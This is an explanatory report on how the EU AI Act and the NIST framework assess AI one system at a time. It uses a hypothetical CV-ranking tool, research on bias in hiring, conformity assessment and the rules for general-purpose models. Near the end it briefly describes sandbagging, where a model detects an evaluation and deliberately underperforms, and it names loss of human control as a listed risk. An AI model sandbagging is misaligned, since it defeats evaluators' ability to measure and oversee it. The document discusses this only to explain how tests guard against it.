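# How the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework assess AI one system at a time, and what critics say this misses

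## Models, systems and deployments: what an assessment can cover

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI. For uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, the company behind an AI product must show that the product meets a list of requirements before putting it on the market. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, have separate duties. The American counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), is voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, issued it in January 2023.

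Critics sometimes describe both frameworks as "single-model certification", a shorthand that fits neither exactly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, so only the general-purpose rules deal with models as such. The high-risk rules deal with whole products, usually without a certificate from an outside body, and NIST issues no certificates at all. The phrase is accurate in that an assessment usually covers one product, or one organisation's own products.

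The criticism comes in three versions. The first is that whether a system does harm depends on the organisation, the people and the task around it, much of which the seller cannot know in advance. The second is that instructions, filters, tools and data change what a model does, so tests of the model do not establish how the product will behave. The third is that systems that each pass their own assessment may still cause harm together when separate companies run them side by side.

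### One hiring tool, four things to assess

A hypothetical product illustrates the differences. A small software company, the vendor, sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor has never trained a model. It pays a large developer for access to a general-purpose language model and sends each application to that model over the internet. The vendor built the rest: a standing instruction to assess candidates fairly and ignore race and sex, a component that extracts text from CVs, a scoring scale, and a screen that shows recruiters the ranked applicants with a sentence about each. Several hundred employers subscribe. Each can add a description of itself and set how strict the ranking should be, and each decides whether its recruiters read the whole list or only the first page.

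The *model* is the trained component alone. Recital 97 of the Act says that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own; they need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. To assess the model, a tester might send it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers.

The *system* is everything the vendor sells. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that a model that scores well on public leaderboards may still fail once a developer embeds it in a product with its own data, filters and multi-step workflows. The same fault can also take a different form in a product. A general-purpose model that makes things up might invent a historical fact when used on its own and a refund policy when used in a customer-service chatbot.

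A *deployment* is one employer's use of the tool, with that employer's company description, strictness setting, vacancies, recruiters and applicants. The *group* is all of those deployments together, plus the rival tools that other employers use and the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

The Act assigns legal roles to some of those involved, but none of the roles covers the group as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The large developer is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of an AI system (a "downstream provider", since it builds on someone else's model), and the employers are deployers. An employer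 that builds a ranking tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. An applicant who polishes a CV with a chatbot at home is most likely neither.

### Why a result at one level may not hold at the next

Hiring is a good test case because researchers have measured it at several levels. Karvonen and Marks (2025) report the clearest results in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models to screen real CVs from the IT field, changed the names to signal race and gender, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In the plain version of the test, which copied earlier studies, those instructions worked, and the four open models in the main comparison showed gaps of less than 2% between Black and White candidates.

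The researchers then added the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer would. With Meta's details and the same instructions, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, went from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6–9% when they could answer only yes or no.

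When Karvonen and Marks let the commercial models reason before answering, the gap disappeared. The vendor of a hiring tool decides whether the model reasons first, so two products built on the same model could get different results in the same bias test. But the gap came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (The researchers used an older Claude model for this condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) The employer controls how strict the tool is, so a vendor could test its finished system, find no bias and sell it in good faith, and the bias could still appear when an employer sets a stricter standard.

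Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It is also not enough for a vendor to remove names. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs, models favoured candidates with ties to historically Black colleges.

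These are simulations with models that developers have since replaced, and even the "realistic" prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description. However, newer work also suggests that instructions are a weak remedy for bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models reading Japanese-format CVs for a Japanese company preferred women, and that an explicit fairness instruction did not remove the preference. The direction of bias is less settled. *BiasLab* (2026), a framework for measuring bias in workplace uses of AI, cites earlier CV-screening research by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. An employer cannot safely assume that a result from one test design, whichever group it favours, applies to its own setup.

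One result in the Karvonen and Marks study suggests that tests outside the field are also worth doing. For each of the four open models, they found the directions in its internal activity that track race and gender, and shifted that activity to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5% in every setting they tried, including the realistic ones, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The model-level fix therefore carried over to new contexts where the system-level fix (the instruction) had not. The vendor in the example could not apply it, because it requires access to the model's internals and the vendor only rents access to its model.

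A deployment also includes the people who use the system, and an employer may not be able to rely on its recruiters to catch a skewed ranking. *BiasLab* cites an experiment in which participants who received recommendations from a race-biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI advice chose across groups at equal rates. If recruiters behave like those participants, the ranking will largely determine whom they choose.

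The evidence about groups of AI systems concerns how particular systems combine. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves to CVs by humans or other models, even when quality is equal. In its simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer's screening software were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. The advantage depends on which chatbot an applicant happened to use and which model the vendor bought. A vendor could look for it only by testing its tool against the output of other companies' products, which an ordinary name-swapping test does not involve.

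The other group effect comes from employers sharing software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) explains that if many employers screen with one model, an applicant it scores poorly can be rejected by all of them, and no single employer would see this in its own records. In data from one hiring-software company, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts 42 models that different employers shared, but very few people had applied to two employers with the same model, so few could have been rejected by the same model twice.

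### Certificates, self-assessment and guidance

People use "certified", "assessed" and "compliant" loosely, but the terms differ. Certification, strictly speaking, is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or an organisation meets certain requirements. Conformity assessment is broader. The Act defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements, without specifying who must demonstrate this. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) describes an internal route, in which the provider checks its own system, and a third-party route, in which a notified body checks it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments.

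For a hiring tool, the internal route applies. The vendor assesses its own product and attaches a CE mark, which is its own declaration that the product conforms. This assessment is mandatory, and the vendor is legally accountable to the authorities if the declaration is false. No vendor has had to make one yet, because the high-risk rules for hiring and the other listed uses, as amended in 2026, apply only from 2 December 2027.

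Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them but do not have to put them through conformity assessment. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce any large-scale risks they find. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these requirements.

The AI RMF is advice on how an organisation can manage the risks of its AI, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations don't have to demonstrate anything to anyone under it, and those that follow it in full receive no certificate or legal protection from NIST. The vendor, the model's developer and each employer could each use it for their own part.

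### A method from product safety

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces the EU's approach to a 1985 resolution in which the Council, which represents the member states' governments, set out a "New Approach" to product rules. The EU reworked the scheme in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that legislators write broad essential requirements and private standards bodies turn these into technical detail. The manufacturer checks its product, attaches the CE mark and may then sell it throughout the EU. The framework covers lifts, toys and medical devices, among other products. The standards can be very specific, with one European standard for toy trampolines and another for children's chemistry sets. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority such as the European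 Medicines Agency examines the product itself before anyone may sell it.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of the draft AI Act's wording came from the 2008 Decision behind this framework. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists "provider", "placing on the market", "conformity assessment" and "substantial modification" among the terms in the final Act that still take their legal meaning from that Decision.

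Lawmakers had decent reasons for borrowing this method, including that it gives them a clear responsible party. The 2008 Decision assigns the assessment to the manufacturer, who, "having detailed knowledge of the design and production process, is best placed" to do it. This argument has some force for AI, since the vendor already knows what instructions and data its tool contains, while an inspector would have to ask.

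People can also test a product. It exists before it is sold, in a version the provider can document, and the law can define when it has become a different product. Under the Act, this happens when someone makes a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The labour market, or all hiring software in Germany, has no such boundaries, and no single company could provide a technical file for it.

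The Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise rules for trade between its members. The first recital of the Commission's proposal, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), gives free movement of AI goods and services across borders as an aim, so that member states cannot each impose their own restrictions. A vendor can therefore sell a system in all 27 member states after one assessment. Makers of machinery and medical devices already had to carry out conformity assessments, and Serban and colleagues note that legislators wanted to avoid making them repeat the work.

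The fit is looser where the requirements concern people's rights. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the Act's repeated references to fundamental rights unusual for a law of this kind. A manufacturer can test a trampoline by loading it until it breaks, but the hiring experiments suggest that there is no comparable bench test for discrimination, because the result changes with the employer's settings.

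The drafters made some allowance for this. Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", although the provider specifies them. Reasonably foreseeable misuse covers uses that result from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in July, legislators acknowledged that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias. Employers that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for this bias where strictly necessary.

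## The EU assessment of a high-risk system: a hiring tool

The vendor in the hiring example has to decide whether its tool is high-risk, build and test it to the Act's requirements, document it, check it, declare that it conforms and register it. The employers who subscribe have their own duties once they start using it. The amending law of July 2026 postponed all of this and changed some details, but left the requirements on risk management, human oversight and accuracy unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the changes article by article.

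### Why a CV-ranking tool is high-risk

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law (Article 6(1)), or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)). Annex III has eight headings, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The employment heading includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

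The vendor cannot avoid this with a disclaimer. A system's intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its instructions and technical documentation, so a line in the manual such as "not for selection decisions" would not help much if the website promised an instant shortlist.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. The system must also fit one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which in EU data protection law means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Scoring applicants on their CVs almost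 certainly qualifies as profiling, so the vendor would be unlikely to win an exemption by arguing that its ranking merely prepares the recruiter's decision. The component that extracts text from CVs might be exempt if the vendor sold it separately.

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before sale and enter the system in an EU database, but must show those reasons only to an authority that asks for them. The Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. So far, the guidelines exist only as a draft.

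Employers can also become providers without meaning to. For example, a company's staff might paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank them. If the chatbot's maker never offered it for hiring, the company has changed its intended purpose, and under Article 25 the company takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The maker must then give the company documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The maker is exempt from this duty if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it could presumably do in its terms of service.

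### What the vendor has to test

Article 9 requires the vendor to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, evaluate them together with the risks of foreseeable misuse, and update its analysis as data comes in from customers. It must reduce risks through design where technically feasible, and otherwise through controls and information for employers. Before sale, it must test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance, and judge any remaining risk acceptable.

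The Act contains no numbers for any of this. To test for bias, the vendor might compare how often the tool recommends an interview for identical CVs with different names. The vendor would have to decide how large a gap to accept and which settings to test, and the choice of settings could easily determine the result. For example, the model whose gap widened when Karvonen and Marks described a real employer could pass a test that left out such a description but fail one that included it.

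Article 9 seems to require the harder test. The tool has a box for the company description and a control for strictness, so an employer that fills in the box and raises the strictness is using the tool as intended. The vendor must also consider the "presumable context" of use and the knowledge it can expect employers to have. Under Article 10, its test data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting as far as the intended purpose requires. Vendors have an incentive to use data from the intended setting, because Article 42 presumes that a system trained and tested on such data meets this requirement. No vendor can test every employer's configuration, but one that ignored the box and the strictness control in its tests would have trouble defending its documentation.

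Other parts of Article 10 fit this product less well, because most of the article's rules concern training data and the vendor did not train a model. For systems developed without training a model, the rules cover only the test data. The text is unclear about whether this limit applies to a system built on a model that someone else trained.

The tool must also keep automatic logs (Article 12). Its instructions for employers must state the accuracy the vendor measured, circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, how the tool performs for particular groups (Article 13). So if the vendor knows that strict settings produce a racial gap and cannot fix it, employers should be able to read about it in the manual. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the vendor again has to work out for itself.

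Article 14 requires the vendor to design the tool so that recruiters can understand its limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In the experiment that *BiasLab* cites, participants closely followed a biased AI, so awareness alone may not be enough.

The vendor also depends on the company that supplies its model. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply, and its amended form expressly covers suppliers of AI models. The amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. This could ease the problem that a vendor renting a model cannot see inside it. But the text bases the level of access on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and it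 does not expressly entitle the vendor to the model's internal activity, which Karvonen and Marks needed for their most effective remedy.

### Who checks the result

Under Article 17, the vendor must have a quality management system with written policies and procedures on thirteen matters, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. It must also compile the technical documentation described in Annex IV, which covers the tool's purpose and design, any third-party model, the test data, signed and dated test reports, the oversight measures, and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The vendor must keep this documentation for ten years.

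For seven of the eight headings in Annex III, including employment, providers must then follow the internal control procedure, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Annex VI, which is only a few lines long, requires the vendor to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, check its own documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirm that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. The vendor cannot choose to have a notified body do the assessment instead. It could commission a private audit, but the audit would have no role in the procedure.

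Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. Makers of regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the Act's requirements added.

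The notified-body route, which the European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes, is considerably more intrusive.

| | Internal control (hiring tools) | Notified body (some biometric systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The provider verifies its own system | The body assesses it, then carries out periodic audits |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines its own file | The body examines the file and, where relevant, has full access to the data sets |
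| Tests | The provider runs them | The body can demand more tests, and runs its own if the provider's do not satisfy it |
| Access to the trained model | Whatever the provider has | The body can obtain access, including to the model's parameters, once other means have failed |
| Outcome | The provider's declaration | A certificate valid for up to four years, and the provider's declaration |

The two routes use the same requirements and largely the same file. They differ in whether anyone outside the company reads the file before the product goes on sale.

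### Declaration, registration and later changes

After finishing its checks, the vendor signs a declaration, under its sole responsibility, that the tool meets the requirements. It adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, its instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. Public authorities that use the tool must also register their use. Private employers do not have to, so the database would not show how many companies screen applicants with the same product.

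The vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43(4)). The most likely change to this tool is that the developer of the underlying model will replace it, which may change every score. Whether this requires a new assessment depends on whether the vendor planned for the change in the original assessment and whether the tool still complies. For example, a new model that the vendor had not planned for and that brought the bias back would require one. A prudent vendor would use the part of Annex IV on predetermined changes to describe model updates in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass.

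An employer that moves the strictness control does not modify the system in the legal sense, because the vendor foresaw this change. But an employer that adapted the tool to select staff for redundancy would probably change its intended purpose. The employer could then become the provider of the adapted tool and have to carry out the whole assessment itself.

### How far the duties reach beyond the product

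Several of these duties concern the people who use a system and the other systems around it. The duty to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse is the broadest. Suppose the instructions tell recruiters to read every application, but recruiters with 800 applications read only the first page of the ranking. The vendor can foresee this, so it has to evaluate the risk. It could then shuffle candidates with nearly equal scores or hide the score until a recruiter has opened the CV.

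However, Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This makes sense in a product law, since a software company cannot hire extra recruiters for its customers. But the provider may therefore leave even a large risk out of its analysis because it is the wrong party to fix it.

Three other provisions mention interaction with other systems. The technical documentation must describe, where applicable, how the tool interacts or can interact with outside software, "including with other AI systems" (Annex IV, point 1(b)). The tool must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in its environment, in particular those that arise from interaction with people or other systems (Article 15(4)). After sale, the vendor must monitor the tool and, where relevant, analyze its interaction with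 other AI systems (Article 72(2)).

Xu found that applicants have an advantage when their chatbot runs on the same model as the screening software, and these provisions may not cover that advantage. The applicant only uploads a document, so the chatbot never connects to the hiring tool, and the vendor could leave the chatbot out of its description of outside software without obviously breaking the rule. Article 15(4) may not apply either, because a preference for a certain writing style is not clearly an error or a fault.

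Article 9 covers the case better, although it never mentions interaction. Vendors know that applicants use chatbots, the effect may disadvantage some groups more than others, and a vendor could reduce it, for example by converting every CV to a standard form before scoring. Article 72(2) could help after launch, but the vendor's logs would not normally show which CVs a chatbot wrote, or which chatbot it was. The vendor would have to suspect the effect first and then run an experiment like Xu's to find it.

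#### What employers must do

Article 26 sets employers' duties for the part of the deployment that the vendor cannot see. Employers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to exercise it, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and they must tell applicants that they are subject to one. They must also monitor the tool, and if they have reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count.

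But a single employer may have little chance of noticing discrimination. Suppose the tool recommends 50% of one group for interview and 44% of another, equally qualified group. An employer would need roughly 1,100 applicants from each group to detect this gap with conventional error rates (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference). Many employers would take years to get that many applicants, and the vendor could have changed the model several times by then.

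The vendor serves several hundred employers, so it has enough data, but it may not know which applicants belong to which group. The amended Act lets employers process data on ethnic origin to look for bias but does not require them to. Under Article 4a, an employer that processes this data must not send it to other parties or let them access it. The employer could presumably give the vendor its overall results, and the vendor could combine these across customers, but Article 26 does not clearly require this.

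The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the part of the Act that most fully considers the context of use. Before first using a system, a deployer describes the process the system will be part of, how long and how often it will be used, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and the planned response if those risks occur. The deployer then notifies the authorities of the results. An employer's assessment could cover the strictness setting, the local applicants and the recruiters' habits together.

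Most employers will not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city council that bought the hiring tool would have to assess its effect on applicants' rights, though it may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one that the vendor carried out. A supermarket chain would not have to, but it may still need a data protection impact assessment under separate EU law, for which Article 26(9) requires it to use the vendor's instructions.

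Each of these duties falls on a single provider or deployer. Under Article 74(11), however, authorities can propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. Such an investigation could cover several competing hiring tools, and is the closest the high-risk rules come to assessing a group of systems. But authorities must already have found a serious risk, and no company has a standing duty to look for one that arises only from the combination of systems.

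### Missing standards and new dates

Because the Act leaves so many thresholds open, a small vendor needs technical standards to know what a competent assessment looks like. The first, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, approved it in June 2026 (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). It was available by 23 July, when BSI, the British national standards body, announced the UK edition in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 14 October as the day the standard entered into force (*CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

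Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, not when a standards body publishes the standard. BSI describes EN 18286 as already providing the presumption, but the June and July announcements do not show that the reference has appeared. A vendor that wants to rely on the presumption should check the Official Journal for the reference.

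Article 40(1) applies the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. A new passage in Article 40(2) refers more broadly to presumed conformity with both groups of rules, so lawmakers seem to assume that the presumption can cover quality management too.

EN 18286 would help with only part of the vendor's work. It covers how a company organises itself, and a well-organised company can still choose a poor bias test. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one part of a broader suite of standards, applicable to every sector. If the rest of the suite is not delivered, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead. It can also do so if it finds that the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, which may matter for hiring tools.

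Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in large part because standards were late. The Official Journal text also cites late guidance, the slow appointment of national authorities, and the risk of significantly higher compliance costs if the rules had applied on the original date of 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include employment, as the law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028.

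Sources differ on when the EU adopted the amendment because they refer to different steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June, which completed the adoption. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, the date in its title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

The postponement could last longer for products already on sale. A system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its provider significantly changes its design after that date. A vendor could therefore launch its hiring tool in November 2027 and stay outside those rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This helps a company that rents a language model less than it helps a machine maker, because the model's developer will eventually retire it, and switching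 to another model could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

### Too weak or too heavy?

Critics object to this procedure for opposite reasons. Some consider it too weak because the vendor chooses the bias measure, the acceptable gap and the test settings, and then confirms that its own product has passed. The vendor has a commercial interest in the result, and no outsider has to read the file before the tool goes on sale.

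Defenders can point to the safeguards that follow the assessment. The declaration makes the vendor legally responsible for compliance. Authorities are entitled to full access to the documentation and data sets, and can obtain the source code if other checks are not enough. If missing information about the underlying model blocks an investigation, the Commission's AI Office can obtain it from the model's developer. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the vendor's documentation through the supervisory authority. These powers are substantial, but somebody has to suspect a problem before using them. A rejected applicant will know that an AI system was used in the decision but will usually have no way to compare the result with anyone else's.

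The Commission could also send hiring tools to notified bodies without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend some or all of that procedure to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. This would not much reassure critics of private assessors, because a provider can choose its notified body and pays it. To limit this conflict of interest, the Act bars notified bodies from offering consultancy on the systems they assess, bars providers from submitting the same application to two bodies, and requires each body to inform the others when it refuses or withdraws an approval. A provider that fails with one body can still apply to another, but the second should know about the refusal.

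Independent assessment would probably catch more files that were prepared carelessly or dishonestly. It would help less with problems that come from outside the product, because the notified body would apply the same Article 9, including its limit on which risks count. The notified body would also have no more information than the vendor about rival products or applicants' chatbots.

The opposite criticism, that the procedure is too burdensome, has had more effect on the law so far. In the amending regulation, legislators acknowledge that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". Small and medium-sized companies, and firms just above that size, may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of their quality management. The Commission may lift some of the Act's requirements for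 products whose own safety laws are at least as protective, and machinery now falls almost entirely under its own law. The hiring vendor benefits from the simpler paperwork and the extra time, but not from the relief for overlapping product laws, because the EU has no separate product law for hiring software.

Supporters of the Act reply that the amendment did not lower the standard of protection. Small firms must still achieve the "degree of rigour" that compliance requires, and the simplified form must still show that the product complies. Part of the burden comes from uncertainty, which will ease if good standards arrive before December 2027. Until then, each vendor has to set its own bias threshold without knowing whether an authority will accept it.

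The cost per employer also depends on how many employers use the product. The vendor can spread the cost of one assessment over several hundred subscribers, whereas an employer that builds its own tool pays for the whole assessment. This gives employers a reason to buy the same few products. If they do, a mistake in any one of those assessments would affect more applicants.

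## The EU rules for general-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The developer that rents its language model to the hiring vendor comes under a separate part of the Act, Chapter V, which covers models rather than finished products. The duties in Chapter V do not depend on an intended purpose. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the July 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules but not these duties.

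### Duties of every provider

Article 3(63), quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It contains no number, but Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, gives the working threshold as 10²³ floating-point operations of training for a model that can generate language. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication.

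Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, if it asks. They must tell companies that build on the model enough for them to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' refusal to let AI developers copy their work. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

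In its own assessment, the hiring vendor would use the information that the model's developer must give downstream companies. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, its licence and the technical means of integrating it, but not the results of bias tests. Oliver and Bommasani drafted the Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer that follows this chapter can meet its duty to inform downstream companies without telling the vendor how the model ranks CVs.

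### The compute threshold

Providers of the most capable models have further duties, because the Act treats these models as carrying systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products built on them. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

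A common rule of thumb allows anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data to estimate this figure. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to adjust the model afterwards:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴, which is 10% below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, although users would probably not notice any difference. A developer this close to the line would also have to count computation that the formula leaves out, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, because the Act's threshold applies to cumulative computation.

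Mistral Small 24B, one of the models in the hiring experiments, has 24 billion parameters and would need about 69 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so it is very probably below the threshold. If so, its developer would have to meet the Article 53 duties but would not have to evaluate the model for systemic risk.

Compute is only a proxy for risk, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it. Many large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion at a time, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to 2.7 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the threshold. Yet it could well be more capable than the 100-billion-parameter model. Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after training. Tools and extra reasoning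 time can make a model more capable, and the amount of harm depends on who uses it and for what.

The Act's drafters acknowledged much of this. Under Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the threshold is "initial", and the Commission should adjust it for better algorithms and hardware and add benchmarks. Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to do so. Compute has one large practical advantage over benchmarks, because a developer knows the figure early, before there is a model to test. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, explains that training takes so much planning that providers should know before they finish whether a model will cross the threshold. They must then notify the Commission within two weeks (Article 52).

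A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none, according to the Commission guidelines summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's parameters, data and compute, as well as its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13*). Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

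Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving a model new tools or permissions can make it more dangerous without automatically bringing stricter duties. The criteria on tools and autonomy partly address this objection by letting the Commission take such changes into account, but the Commission must still notice them and make a decision about each model.

### From identifying a risk to reporting an incident

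Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted over nine months with input from more than a thousand participants and completed in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments.

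A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then follows a cycle for each model. Suppose the developer behind the hiring tool is about to release a new model that is good at finding flaws in software.

The developer identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose, drawing on broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer writes scenarios for each risk, such as one in which a criminal group uses the model to hack into hospitals.

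To analyse a risk, the developer gathers information that does not come from the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with experts. It works out how the scenario could unfold and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate".

*Evaluate.* Developers test the model to inform that estimate. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model that has been through the process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

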